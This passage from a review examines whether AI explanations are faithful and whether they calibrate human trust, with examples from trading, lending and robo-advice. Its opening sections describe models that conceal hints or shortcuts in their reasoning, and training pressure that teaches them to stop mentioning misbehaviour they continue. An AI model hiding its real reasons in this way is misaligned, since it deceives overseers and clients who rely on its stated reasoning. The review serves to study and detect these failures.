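Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, applied this test to 12 reasoning models with publicly available parameters. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, such as an answer suggested by the user. Young then checked whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint in the 10,276 cases where it had influenced the answer. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. In an earlier test with the same kinds of hint, Chen and colleagues (2025) found rates of 25 per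 cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

The models acknowledged hints based on the user's opinion only 53.9 per cent of the time. A financial client may well state an opinion before asking for advice, so an adviser's model could agree with that opinion and present its answer as independent analysis.

A keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young suggests the models suppress it. A simpler explanation is that final answers are shorter and leave out much of the reasoning. Either way, a client who sees only the answer would usually not learn about the hint.

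Exact rates from different studies are hard to compare. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

### How training can hide the real reason

RL usually rewards the model for its final answer, so mentioning a shortcut earns no reward. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) demonstrates this with arithmetic problems that come with a hint. The hint is correct 75 per cent of the time during training, so a model can score about 75 per cent by copying it. With ordinary RL, the model increasingly followed wrong hints but rarely mentioned them. A trading model could learn to copy a broker's rating in the same way if the rating was usually right.

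*RFEval* (2026) tests whether a model's answer depends on its reasoning by altering the reasoning instead of the question. If the model relies on its reasoning, a planted error should either change the answer or prompt an explicit correction. Sometimes the model instead gives the right answer without acknowledging the error. The paper finds that RL-style training can make reasoning less faithful, because it rewards a correct answer even when the text before it makes no sense.

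Training a model on what it writes in its reasoning can make it less likely to mention the shortcuts it takes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the beginning of training to 36.4 per cent by the end.

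Over the same run, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26 per cent. Judged by its reasoning alone, the model would have seemed to be improving when its behaviour was getting worse. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop in mentions. The first run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

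A bank could cause the same problem by penalising a trading model whenever its reasoning mentions a forbidden motive, such as favouring the bank's own holdings. The model may then learn to stop writing about the motive while making the same trades. Penalising the trades rather than the reasoning would be safer.

Another approach is to reward reasoning that helps a reader predict what the model would do with a different input. In one example from *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), a model answered "yes" to a question but switched to "no" when the user expressed an opinion. Before this training, its reasoning did not mention the opinion. Afterwards, the model argued for "yes" and then wrote that it was deferring to the user. A second language model could read this and correctly predict that the model would answer "yes" if the user gave no opinion.

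The paper also describes the opposite fault, where location is listed as a key feature in the model's reasoning, but changing the input shows that the model hardly relied on it. A test only for missing reasons would not catch this. Checking a stated reason requires changing the feature it names and seeing whether the answer changes.

### Tests on loans and trades

The closest financial example is *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), which asked seven general-purpose language models to approve or reject 2,500 synthetic loan applications. Another language model looked at a small sample of the applications and suggested features that might influence the decisions. For each feature, the method created two versions of an application, one that emphasised the feature and one that removed it.

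Some decisions will change by chance, but chance should change about as many in one direction as in the other. The method therefore counts the applications that the model approves only with the feature, D⁺, and those it approves only without it, D⁻. It reports an unmentioned bias if two conditions hold:

- D⁺ and D⁻ differ by more than chance would explain.
- The model cites the feature as a reason in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where the decision changed.

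Writing that the feature was "not a factor" counts as citing it, but just repeating the feature does not. Here, bias means any consistent effect on decisions, whether or not it is unfair.

Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a net difference of about 93 applications. It cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair, a sentence about religious affiliation turned a rejection into an approval. The applicant's debt was the same share of income in both versions, but the model treated it as a decisive problem in the rejection and wrote in the approval that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed it. Either explanation would have looked reasonable to someone who saw only that one.

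The evidence for some of the other biases is weaker. Across the lending, hiring and university admissions tasks, the 95 per cent confidence intervals for about a third of the reported biases included zero. The models are also older than today's best, and Arcuschin and colleagues used them without training them to lend. But the test needs only inputs and outputs, so a bank or an outside auditor could repeat it on a current model.

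Evidence from trading is less direct. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) uses a language model to label whether a trading model's daily reasoning refers to its current holdings, past prices or news. These labels record what the reasoning mentions, not what affected the trade. The paper also finds that delaying the models' trades reduces their performance. This suggests that the trades depend on current information, but it doesn't show which information.

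*Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) changes the feedback given to trading models. Placebo feedback could make a model sound more aware of risk, while false audit reports could make it too cautious. The paper concludes that a model can write about a risk limit without basing its decision on that limit. A compliance officer who reads "position reduced to stay within the risk limit" should therefore check whether the model would have taken a larger position under a higher limit.

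No published test appears to do this for a language model trained by RL to trade. Researchers could start with news. On days when the model's explanation cites a headline, they could remove the headline, keep the prices and holdings the same, and see whether the trade changes over repeated runs. They could do the same on days when the model received a headline but didn't cite it. The first set of runs would show how often the model cites a headline that didn't affect the trade, and the second would show how often it leaves out one that did.

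## Do explanations make people's trust more accurate?

Explanations have often helped people predict what an RL agent will do next or work out why it failed. It is much less clear whether they help people decide when to follow the agent, because none of the main RL studies recorded how often people accepted its good decisions and rejected its bad ones. Two studies outside RL come closer to testing this. One found no benefit from counterfactuals, and the other found a large benefit that depends partly on how often the AI was wrong.

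### Ratings, predictions and actions

The easiest way to measure trust is to ask people how much they agree, usually on a scale from 1 to 5, with statements about the system, such as that it is reliable or safe. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) notes that these ratings can be unreliable and biased, and that people misinterpret the statements, so the paper measures reliance instead.

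Researchers also test how well people understand the agent by asking them to predict its next action. *Features of Explainability* (2022) classifies such predictions as objective measures, and ratings of trust and satisfaction as subjective ones. In the earlier research it reviews, people mostly liked counterfactual explanations, but the few studies with objective tests gave mixed results.

Someone can understand an agent well without knowing when to trust it. A trader who has learned the keep-or-sell agent's rule can predict every sale but can't tell from the rule whether those sales make money.

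Reliance is easiest to see in what people do with advice, but a trader who approves a recommended sale may have been about to sell anyway. Researchers can check this by recording her decision before and after she sees the advice.

### One hundred recommendations

Suppose a system recommends either keeping or selling in each of 100 cases, and 70 of its recommendations are right. Because there are only two options, anyone who rejects a wrong recommendation makes the right decision.

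| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed (out of 70) | 60 | 67 |
| Wrong recommendations followed (out of 30) | 15 | 27 |
| All recommendations followed | 75 | 94 |
| Correct decisions | 75 | 70 |

Without explanations, people make 75 correct decisions, 60 by following correct recommendations and 15 by rejecting wrong ones. With explanations, they follow 7 more correct recommendations but also 12 more wrong ones, so they make only 70 correct decisions, no better than if they had followed every recommendation.

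A study that used only the 70 right recommendations would not have shown this. People would have made the right decision in 96 per cent of those cases with explanations and 86 per cent without, so the explanations would have seemed helpful.

The number of correct decisions also depends on how often the system is wrong. In this example, explanations lead people to follow an extra 10 per cent of the right recommendations and an extra 40 per cent of the wrong ones. If the system were right in 90 cases and people followed it at the same rates, explanations would raise the number of correct decisions from 82 to 87. At these rates, explanations increase correct decisions only if the system is right more than 80 per cent of the time. The gap between how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice doesn't depend on how often the system is wrong. Here, explanations shrink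 that gap from 36 percentage points to 6.

Lower reliance isn't always an improvement either. An explanation that made people suspicious of every recommendation might lead them to follow only 46 of the right ones and 9 of the wrong ones. They would over-rely on the system less often than people without explanations, but make only 67 correct decisions.

DHInsights reports a similar pattern from a study in which laypeople used an AI system's diagnoses. When the AI was right, explanations written by a language model improved people's accuracy by 13.4 per cent, more than the AI's answer alone did. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1 per cent with the explanations and by 14.6 per cent with the answer alone.

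Researchers first have to decide which of a trading agent's recommendations count as wrong, and the next month's price is an unreliable way to judge. In the simulated market used earlier, keeping the share makes money on average, but the price rises in only 52 per cent of months, so "keep" would count as wrong almost half the time if judged by the price alone. Researchers can avoid this problem by averaging over many simulated outcomes or by giving the agent a known fault.

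### How well people understand the agents

Most teams that developed the RL methods described earlier also tested them on people. The table shows how well those people understood the agents.

| Study | People | What they had to work out | With the method | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madumal and colleagues | 120 | The agent's next action | 10.9 points out of 16 | 8.5 with no explanation |
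| Huber and colleagues | 81 | What each agent cares about | 1.65 points out of 3 | 0.80 with no explanation |
| Gajcin and Dusparic | 121 | The agent's next action | 76.2% | 70.9% with GANterfactual-RL |
| Amitai and colleagues, study 1 | 115 | Which rewards the agent prefers | 42% with COViz | 31% with no explanation |
| Amitai and colleagues, study 2 | 49 | Which rewards the agent prefers | 40% with COViz | 48% with reward bars |
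| Singh and colleagues | 70 | Why the agent failed | 65% | 27% with no explanation |
| Zhang and colleagues | 8 | What happens next in the game | 8 out of 8 | 4 out of 8 with SHAP scores |

The 120 people in Madumal and colleagues' study watched short clips of the *StarCraft II* agent and asked "why" or "why not" questions about its actions. They then predicted its next action in eight new clips. A correct prediction earned 2 points and "I don't know" earned 1, so answering "I don't know" every time would have earned 8 points. The group without explanations averaged only slightly more. The averages hardly changed when the researchers gave no points for "I don't know", and were equivalent to about 5.5 correct predictions out of eight with causal explanations and 4.2 without. Adding detail to the causal explanations didn't help. People who saw the detailed version averaged 10.2 points, which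 was not significantly higher than the average for the group without explanations.

Gajcin and Dusparic recruited 153 people and analysed the 121 who passed their attention checks. Each person studied ten decisions by each of two agents in the grid world, with counterfactual states beside them, and then predicted ten more decisions without help. People who saw RACCER's counterfactuals did significantly better than people who saw GANterfactual-RL's. But the study had no group without explanations, so we can't tell whether either method was better than no explanation.

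Amitai and colleagues asked people which of two rewards, such as high speed or changing lanes, a driving agent gave more weight. In the larger study, each person saw only one kind of explanation. People were right 45 per cent of the time with reward bars alone and 64 per cent with the bars and COViz together. In the smaller study, everyone used all three kinds, and the combination again did best, at 63 per cent. Practice may have helped there, because the combination always came last, but the larger study doesn't have that problem. The paper describes COViz and the reward bars as better than random even on their own, but 45 per cent is better than guessing only if the questions had more than two possible answers.

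Zhang and colleagues call their study exploratory. The eight participants were experts who had played strategy games for more than 1,000 hours on average. They answered some questions with CausalXRL's graph for the current situation and others with SHAP scores and access to earlier moments in the game. One question was which of the agent's units would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units. Players can read an answer directly from the graph's arrows, so the perfect score partly shows that the experts could read the graph.

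Not every test showed an improvement. *ACTER* (2024) explains an RL agent's failures by showing how a different sequence of earlier actions could have avoided them. People saw examples of car crashes with either these explanations or ones that suggested no action. They rated the *ACTER* explanations as significantly more useful, detailed and actionable, but were no better at diagnosing or correcting the failures with them.

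### More understanding without more trust

Madumal and colleagues also asked people how confident they were in the agent and how predictable, reliable and safe they found it. Average ratings were high with causal explanations, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that people may need more time with the agent, or that it "is simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player".

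If the agent did play badly, raising people's trust in it would have been a fault in the explanations. The study can't show whether it was, because it set no standard for how much trust the agent deserved. Any study that treats higher trust ratings as the goal has the same problem.

Some questionnaires measure trust in the explanation rather than in the agent. Gajcin and Dusparic asked whether the explanations were trustworthy and found no significant difference between RACCER and GANterfactual-RL. A trader could trust an explanation and conclude from it that the agent is untrustworthy.

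In Zhang and colleagues' study, the experts gave average ratings of 4.38 out of 5 for confidence, 4.00 for predictability and 4.75 for reliability. For reliability, they rated whether the explanations were consistent with the agents' strategies, so that rating too is mainly about the explanations. The experts didn't rate the SHAP scores on the same statements, so the ratings can't show that the graphs increased anyone's trust.

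Amitai and colleagues didn't measure trust or reliance, but they asked people how confident they were in their own answers. In the larger study, people who saw COViz with reward bars understood the agents much better than people who saw only COViz, and were right 64 per cent of the time rather than 42 per cent. They were no more confident, though, with an average rating of 4.03 out of 5 compared with 4.04.

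People's preferences were just as poor a guide to how well they did. In the smaller study, 28 of the 49 participants ranked COViz first and 26 ranked the combination last, although participants did best with the combination. Some found looking at both confusing. In the larger study, the group that saw no explanations had the highest average satisfaction and the fewest right answers, though the differences in satisfaction were not significant.

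### Choosing an agent for a job

A better test of trust is to ask people which agent they would use. Huber and colleagues trained three *Pacman* agents with different rewards. One earned the most by eating ghosts that had turned blue, one earned rewards only for eating power pills, and one earned a little for every step it survived. People saw five situations for each agent and picked the objects that mattered most to it. They then chose which agent in each pair should play for them, once to score the most points and once to survive the longest.

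The researchers determined the right choices by having each agent play 50 games. Two agents survived for almost the same length of time, so the researchers left out that comparison, and each person made five choices.

The GANterfactual-RL pictures doubled people's scores for understanding the agents but didn't help them choose between agents. If anything, people who saw the pictures chose slightly worse than those who saw no counterfactuals. Huber and colleagues suggest that the choice also required knowledge of the game. An aggressive agent can score more points by eating blue ghosts, but many people assume that an agent that survives longer will score more. Similarly, an investor might understand that an agent sells in volatile markets and still not know whether that suits her savings.

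The gain in understanding may also be smaller than it looks. The researchers excluded people who never looked at the counterfactuals, and the GANterfactual-RL group shrank from 30 to 23. The group without counterfactuals kept all 30 members because the rule could not apply to it. The people who remained in the GANterfactual-RL group may have been more attentive than average.

Gajcin and Dusparic found no benefit from RACCER on a similar test. One agent kept costs low and the other finished quickly, and people had to choose which to use for each aim. They chose correctly 53 per cent of the time with RACCER and 59 per cent with GANterfactual-RL, a difference that was not significant. Random guessing would have given 50 per cent.

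Spotting a broken agent seems easier. In Olson and colleagues' study, people had to tell a normal *Space Invaders* agent from one that couldn't see the laser cannon at the bottom of the screen. Many more people identified the faulty agent when they saw generated counterfactuals than when they saw the most similar stored images. People who saw the stored images often found them or the highlighted changes confusing.

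This result is surprising because most of the generated pictures didn't produce the action they were supposed to explain. Huber and colleagues argue that people could still find the fault because the pictures changed other objects but not the cannon. A trading agent that had stopped receiving volatility data might be just as easy to spot, since no valid nearest counterfactual would change volatility. An agent that used all its inputs but gave one too much weight would be harder to judge.

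### Higher trust in an agent that failed

Singh and colleagues report a significant increase in trust, but it is unclear what people trusted more. Thirty-seven people saw pictures of the scene the coffee-making agent would have expected, and 33 did not. Everyone watched the agent fail in four scenarios and chose a cause from 16 options, each pairing an object with something that could have happened to it. When someone had moved an essential object, 86 per cent chose the right cause with the pictures and 33 per cent without them. When someone had removed an object the recipe didn't need, only 27 per cent did with the pictures and 3 per cent without them.

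People then rated eight statements about trust. The researchers' hypothesis was about trust in the agent, but the one statement they quote is "I am wary of the tool". The study's satisfaction questions asked about the "error reports" people had received, so some people may have thought "the tool" meant the error reports.

People's higher trust makes sense if they were rating the report, because the report with pictures had helped them find the causes. But if they were rating the agent, the explanations made them trust an agent that had failed every time they saw it and that the researchers had deliberately trained to be brittle.

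Higher trust in the agent could still be reasonable in some situations. Someone who knows that the agent failed because an ingredient was missing might rely on it in a kitchen where nothing is missing. The researchers could have tested this by showing people new kitchens, asking where they would let the agent make coffee, and then running the agent in each one. People with calibrated trust would choose the kitchens where it succeeds.

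### Counterfactuals when the AI is wrong

Outside RL, several researchers have compared how people use good and bad AI outputs. *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* describes four experiments on questions such as whether a man who had been drinking was over the legal limit. When the AI was right, people judged counterfactual explanations more helpful than causal ones. Counterfactual explanations didn't make people better at predicting the AI's decisions, but did make their own decisions more accurate. Both advantages disappeared when the AI was wrong.

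De Brito Duarte, Correia and colleagues (2023), in *AI Trust*, measured how often people followed an AI system's advice. They recruited 215 people and analysed data from 211. Participants played a game in which they decided whether to eat or avoid 12 mushrooms, with an AI recommendation for each one. Everyone played twice, once with a system that was 96 per cent accurate and once with one that was 60 per cent accurate. Players saw feature importance scores, counterfactual mushrooms or no explanation, and learned after each decision whether it was a good one. The table shows how often they followed the recommendations.

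| Explanation | 96% accurate system | 60% accurate system | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | 93% | 75% | 18 points |
| Counterfactual | 84% | 81% | 3 points |
| None | 84% | 84% | 0 points |

People who saw feature importance scores followed the accurate system more, and the inaccurate system less, than the other groups did. Counterfactuals made no significant difference compared with no explanation.

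The paper nevertheless warns that explanations seem to lead to over-reliance when a system may be unreliable. It bases this warning on questionnaires, in which people shown feature importance scores reported more trust in both systems. But those people followed the inaccurate system less than anyone else, which is evidence against over-reliance. Reported trust also did not match behaviour across the study as a whole. Average trust fell from 5.34 to 4.05 out of 7 when the system was inaccurate, but people without explanations followed it just as often.

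The paper reports how often people followed each system overall, but not separately for right and wrong recommendations, so these figures still don't show whether people rejected the wrong ones. If a system is right in 60 of 100 cases, someone who follows 75 recommendations might follow all 60 right ones and 15 wrong ones. They would then reject the other 25 wrong ones and make 85 correct decisions. Or they might follow all 40 wrong ones and only 35 right ones, and make 35 correct decisions.

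De Brito Duarte and colleagues suggest that feature importance scores helped because they gave people a sense of how uncertain the system was, while counterfactuals may be hard for non-experts to understand. A counterfactual could convey some of that uncertainty if it showed how close the decision was. For the keep-or-sell agent, a sale that would have changed at a volatility of 29.9 per cent is a closer decision than one that would have changed at 25 per cent, although a close decision isn't necessarily a mistake.

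### A clinical study in favour of counterfactuals

Lee and Chew report much better results for counterfactuals in *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*. Seven therapists and ten laypeople watched videos of stroke survivors raising a hand to the mouth as if to drink, and scored the quality of the movement. They scored each video first on their own and again after seeing the AI's score. Depending on the condition, the AI's score came with either the three features most important to it or those features and a counterfactual. The counterfactual described how the movement would have had to differ for the AI to give another score.

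Each person judged eight cases per condition, and the researchers chose the cases so that the AI was right in three and wrong in five. The table shows how people's final decisions differed when they also had counterfactuals.

| | Therapists | Laypeople | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong scores accepted | 11 fewer out of 35 | 28 fewer out of 50 | 39 fewer out of 85 |
| Right scores rejected | 6 more out of 21 | 4 more out of 30 | 10 more out of 51 |
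| Net gain in right decisions | 5 out of 56 | 24 out of 80 | 29 out of 136 |

The paper's main claim is that counterfactuals reduced over-reliance by 21 per cent. That figure (29 out of 136) is actually the net gain in right decisions. Over-reliance fell by more than that, as people accepted wrong scores 46 percentage points less often, but they also rejected right scores 20 points more often.

The net gain depends heavily on the choice of cases. When the AI is wrong in five cases out of eight, almost anything that makes people more sceptical will improve their decisions. At the rates in the table, counterfactuals would stop helping once the AI was right about 70 per cent of the time. If it was right in 85 of 100 cases, people would reject about 17 more right scores and only 7 more wrong ones, so they would make about 10 more mistakes. People might behave differently with a better AI, but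 the study can't rule out that counterfactuals would make their decisions worse.

A before-and-after comparison also shows a smaller benefit. Lee and Chew measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases people identify with the share of their identifications that are correct. When the AI was wrong, seeing its output lowered laypeople's F1 score by 18 points with features alone and by 14 points with counterfactuals added. For therapists, the drops were 8.6 and 2.8 points. The 4-point difference for laypeople is hard to reconcile with 28 fewer mistakes in 50 cases. One possible reason is that people's first judgements were better in the counterfactual condition. Another is that the movement scores run from 0 to 2, so someone who rejects a wrong score may still choose another wrong one.

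Average trust was 74 out of 100 with features alone and 45 with counterfactuals added. Lee and Chew point out that 45 is closer to the AI's accuracy in the study, which was 37.5 per cent. But people were rating how far they could trust the AI's scores and analysis, not estimating how often it was right. They also found the version with counterfactuals more frustrating and harder work, so their lower trust may partly reflect annoyance. They took 75 seconds per decision with it instead of 57, and the extra time may be what helped. If so, a different explanation that slowed people down might have worked as well.

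### Showing an explanation only when trust is high

The timing of explanations may matter if they work by making people stop and think. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tests counter-explanations, which give reasons against the AI's recommendation. When they appeared only at moments of high trust, over-reliance at those moments fell by 10 to 23 per cent and the accuracy of people's final decisions improved by 8 to 20 per cent. The gains were smaller across all cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed.

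Counter-explanations helped less when people saw them every time. In one task, people with high trust did worse with constant counter-explanations than with none. The paper suggests this is because people look less closely at something that is always there.

A trader who approves dozens of an agent's sales a day might stop reading the counterfactual beside each one. A bank could show counterfactuals only after she has approved many sales in a row without changing any. But a long run of approvals may also mean that the agent has been right, so the bank would need to check some of those sales before concluding that she trusts it too much.

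## Do explanations help investors decide when to follow automated advice?

Investors can usually accept or reject automated advice, but there is little evidence that explanations help them tell good recommendations from bad ones. Of five experiments on trading or financial advice, only Portelli's explained a reinforcement-learning agent, and none tested counterfactual explanations. The other four show how people respond to simpler explanations and how bad outcomes affect their trust.

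### Clear explanations of a trading agent

Portelli showed 12 people seven explanations of the Dow Jones trading agents and their market. The thesis calls them novices, although each had studied finance or economics, worked in a related industry or traded shares. Each explanation paired a chart with a written description. For example, one showed how SHAP scores changed over the year, and another showed the decision tree fitted to the TD3 agent. After each explanation, the participants rated several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

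Participants rated statements about clarity 4.38 on average. They rated statements about trust, such as "I would trust this explanation in a real trading scenario", 3.13 on average, close to neutral. The trust figure may be too low, because the thesis's appendix shows that nine people agreed or strongly agreed with that statement and three were neutral, which gives an average of 3.9. Participants' overall trust rating at the end of the study was 3.75.

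We can't tell from these figures whether the explanations changed anyone's trust, because no control group saw the agents' trades without explanations. Participants also didn't have to accept or reject any trades, so we don't know what someone who gave a trust rating of 3 would have done with a real recommendation. Portelli didn't include any trades known to be mistakes, so even if the average rating had been 5, we wouldn't know whether the agents deserved that trust. With only 12 people, the average is also uncertain by about 0.6 points in either direction if individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point.

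The ratings suggest that a clear explanation can mislead. After seeing the TD3 agent's tree, nine of the 12 participants agreed that they could follow the agent's decision process. But the tree's decisions often differed from the agent's, and the description beside the tree left this out. Before the study, some participants wrote that they worried people might rely too much on explanations that seem persuasive but are not well founded.

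### What real clients did

Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi (2026), in *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices*, ran a randomised trial with people investing their own money through a French robo-adviser, an online service that recommends investments automatically. A fixed rule turns each client's questionnaire answers into a risk score from 2 to 10. A score of 2 puts 15 per cent of the money in shares, and a score of 10 puts all of it in shares. Clients can accept the recommended score or choose another. For about half of the 4,645 contracts in the trial, clients also saw a bar chart that explained the score.

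Clients accepted the recommendation in 55.3 per cent of cases with the chart and 54.6 per cent without it. Because the sample was large, the true difference probably lies between a fall of about 2 percentage points and a rise of about 3.5, which is good evidence that the chart didn't greatly increase acceptance. The device clients used predicted acceptance better than the chart did, with the odds of accepting about 37 per cent higher on a phone than on a computer. But clients chose their own devices, so the device may not be the cause.

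Many clients seem to have known what they wanted before they saw the recommendation. They chose a riskier portfolio than the recommended one in 1,645 cases and a safer one in 448. Almost three quarters of those who turned down a score of 8 chose a 10.

The trial can't show whether the explanations improved anyone's decision, because it had no independent standard for which recommendations were unsuitable, and choices can get better or worse without changing the acceptance rate. The data also include only people who signed a contract, so any clients the chart put off altogether are missing.

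The chart gave clients little they could check because it described a typical person with the same score, not how the client's own answers affected it. A counterfactual could, for example, tell a client that her score would have been 6 instead of 8 if she had answered that she might need the money within three years. If she does expect to need it, she would then know to change her answer. The firm could calculate such explanations exactly, since it knows the whole scoring rule.

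Bertrand, Eagan and Maxwell (2023) came closer to measuring the quality of people's decisions in *Questioning the ability of feature-based explanations to empower non-experts*. They built a simplified robo-adviser for life insurance that explained its recommendations in terms of the client's characteristics, as European financial law requires. They then measured appropriate reliance, which assumes that people should reject some of the advice. Compared with no explanation, the explanations improved neither appropriate reliance nor understanding. Versions with more text, written as a dialogue, made people trust the recommendations more, sometimes to their detriment.

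In the mushroom game, by contrast, feature importance scores were associated with better use of an AI system's advice, so the value of such scores may depend on the task. Few people can judge whether a life-insurance plan suits them from knowing which of their answers mattered most.

### After one bad recommendation

*Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (Ben David, Resheff and Tron, 2021) reports a study of how people decide whether to keep using an adviser that is usually right but sometimes wrong. In the study, 449 people played an online game about running a lemonade stand. Each day, players saw a weather forecast and the price of lemons and decided how many cups to make, from 1 to 10. From the third day, they could use an adviser's number instead of their own. They earned game coins worth 2 US cents each.

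The researchers gave everyone equally good advice but varied the text that came with it. One group saw only the algorithm's recommendation. A second group also read that the recommendation was based on several years of data from lemonade stands. A third group's sentence added the player's previous sales and market demand to the list of data. A fourth group read the second group's sentence with the words "with 90 percent certainty" added. A fifth group was told the advice came from a human expert.

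On the first day of advice, 73 per cent of people who saw the certainty figure followed it, compared with an average of 57 per cent for the other wordings. The advice was then perfect until the seventh day, when the adviser recommended 10 cups and nobody wanted any. The next day, the share of people following the advice fell from about 92 per cent to 54 per cent in the group without an explanation, a fall of 41 per cent. The fall was 21 per cent in the group with the certainty figure and 16 per cent in the group with the longer list of data.

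In this game, people who returned to the adviser were right to do so, because its advice was accurate again from the next day. But the same explanations might also have kept people loyal to an adviser that had stopped working. The wording was the same every day apart from the number of cups, so it couldn't warn players that the seventh day's advice was wrong. The explanations also said that the adviser had learned from years of sales, when in fact the game gave it the exact demand in advance on the days it was right. A firm could therefore use a false explanation to keep more customers after a mistake, and to charge them more. People who saw an explanation of the algorithm were willing to pay an average of 1.77 coins for further advice, compared with 1.01 coins without one.

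An option to follow the advice automatically had a larger effect on how many players used it than any of the explanations did. On the eleventh day, players gained an autopilot that followed the adviser's number without showing it to them. The share of players using the advice, with or without the autopilot, rose from 66 per cent to 94 per cent, which was higher than before the mistake.

*Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* (Han and Ko, 2025) used a more realistic setting, but the choices were hypothetical. In the first experiment, 189 Korean adults who had invested in funds read identical advice from either a human expert or an AI adviser. Average trust was slightly higher for the AI (4.79 out of 7) than for the human expert (4.44).

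In a second experiment, 294 people received three rounds of advice, again from a human or an AI. In the second round, about two thirds of them learned that the recommended fund had lost money. Half of this group then read an explanation that covered causes such as falling biotech shares and the effects of interest rates, and stressed diversification. The table shows average trust, with human and AI advisers combined.

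| Group | Trust in round 1 | Trust in round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, then an explanation | 4.50 | 4.75 |
| Loss, no explanation | 4.55 | 4.73 |
| No loss | 4.60 | 4.88 |

Trust fell after the loss, and it did not fall significantly more for the AI than for the human adviser. Han and Ko conclude that the explanation repaired trust, because trust recovered more between the second and third rounds among people who read an explanation. But the two groups that saw a loss started and finished with almost the same level of trust, so the larger recovery must mean that trust had fallen further in the group with explanations. People appear to have given their second-round ratings before they read the explanation, so it can't have caused that deeper fall. The larger recovery is therefore much weaker evidence that explanations repair trust than it first seems.

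It is also unclear how far trust should have fallen after the loss. A fund can lose money after sound advice, so one loss is very little evidence about the person or program that recommended it. Han and Ko found that people with more financial knowledge reacted more sharply to the loss. They interpret this as better calibration, which would be reasonable if the loss had shown the adviser to be incompetent.

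### Good decisions that lose money

Even the lemonade adviser's mistake was a reasonable bet given only that day's forecast, which was sunny. Forecasts in the game were right 80 per cent of the time, and under the game's rules, average demand after a sunny forecast is 7.8 cups. If a cup costs 0.5 coins to make and sells for 1 coin, making 10 cups earns an average of 2.8 coins, close to the 3.0 earned by the best choice, 9 cups. A player who followed the advice lost 5 coins because of unusually bad luck. Many players then stopped following the adviser, even though its advice was about to be right again.

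Luck matters far more in a market. Suppose a good adviser makes one keep-or-sell recommendation a month and is right 55 per cent of the time, while a worthless one is right 50 per cent of the time. Over a year, the good adviser has a 53 per cent chance of being right more often than wrong, and the worthless one has a 39 per cent chance. If an investor starts out thinking she is equally likely to have either adviser, and hers is right more often than wrong that year, she should be only 58 per cent confident that she has the good one.

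She would need more than 600 monthly recommendations, or over 50 years, for a reasonably reliable test. With such a test, she would recognise the good adviser 80 per cent of the time and mistake a worthless one for a good one 5 per cent of the time. By then the market would have changed and the firm would have retrained the agent many times, so the early results would come from what was effectively a different adviser.

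Some trading agents produce useful feedback much sooner. An execution agent places many orders a day, and its bank can compare each price with a benchmark. Daily results from a portfolio agent that trades shares in thirty companies are less informative than thirty independent results, because shares tend to rise and fall together and one good day for the market can make most of the agent's purchases look like good choices.

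If investors judge an adviser by its latest result, their trust will mostly depend on luck. An explanation could help by persuading them that a loss was compatible with good advice, but a bad adviser can give the same explanation after every loss. To tell a good adviser from a bad one, an investor needs to know what the adviser predicted before the result and how accurate its predictions have been over many decisions.

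### Profits that might have been

A counterfactual outcome can make the problem worse if the investor sees it after the price has moved. Suppose the keep-or-sell agent sells a share that would lose an average of 0.5 per cent over the next month, with the same typical monthly swing as before, 8.7 per cent. Selling is the right decision for an investor who wants the higher average return, but the share will rise in about 48 per cent of such months.

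If the trader receives a message a month after every sale showing the profit or loss she would have made by keeping the share, nearly half of the messages will show a missed gain, averaging 6.8 per cent. The rest will show an avoided loss, averaging 7.1 per cent. The overall benefit of selling is small compared with these gains and losses, which are almost equally common. Even if every message were accurate, she would therefore need many years of them to learn that the agent was right to sell.

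Hindsight adds to the difficulty. Once the trader knows that the share rose by 7 per cent, she may remember signs that it would rise and conclude that the agent missed them. If the agent would have kept the share at a volatility below 25 per cent, she may also want to raise that threshold to 35 per cent, although one month's result gives her almost no reason to do so.

A firm could also exploit the same noise. An agent that sold shares at random would avoid a loss with roughly half of its sales. If the firm sent clients messages only about those sales, it would truthfully report how much money the agent had saved each time, and clients would come to trust an agent with no skill.

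A fairer message would include both the share's 7 per cent rise after the sale and the forecast at the time of the sale, when keeping the share had an expected return of −0.5 per cent and about an even chance of making money. It could also include the average result of all the agent's similar sales. A counterfactual state avoids part of the problem because the trader can see it before deciding whether to approve the sale.

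None of the five experiments tested messages like these, so it is uncertain how strongly investors would react. The sharp drop in use after one bad day at the lemonade stand suggests they could react strongly.

### Track records and statements of uncertainty

Simpler information may be more useful than an explanation, particularly when someone is deciding whether to use an adviser for the first time. Two of the lemonade-stand groups read sentences that differed only in whether they included the 90 per cent certainty figure, so comparing them isolates the figure's effect. Including it raised initial use of the advice, but listing more kinds of data did not. A plausible reason is that people can't judge how often the advice is right from a list of inputs, but they can from the certainty figure, which was consistent with the adviser's actual performance.

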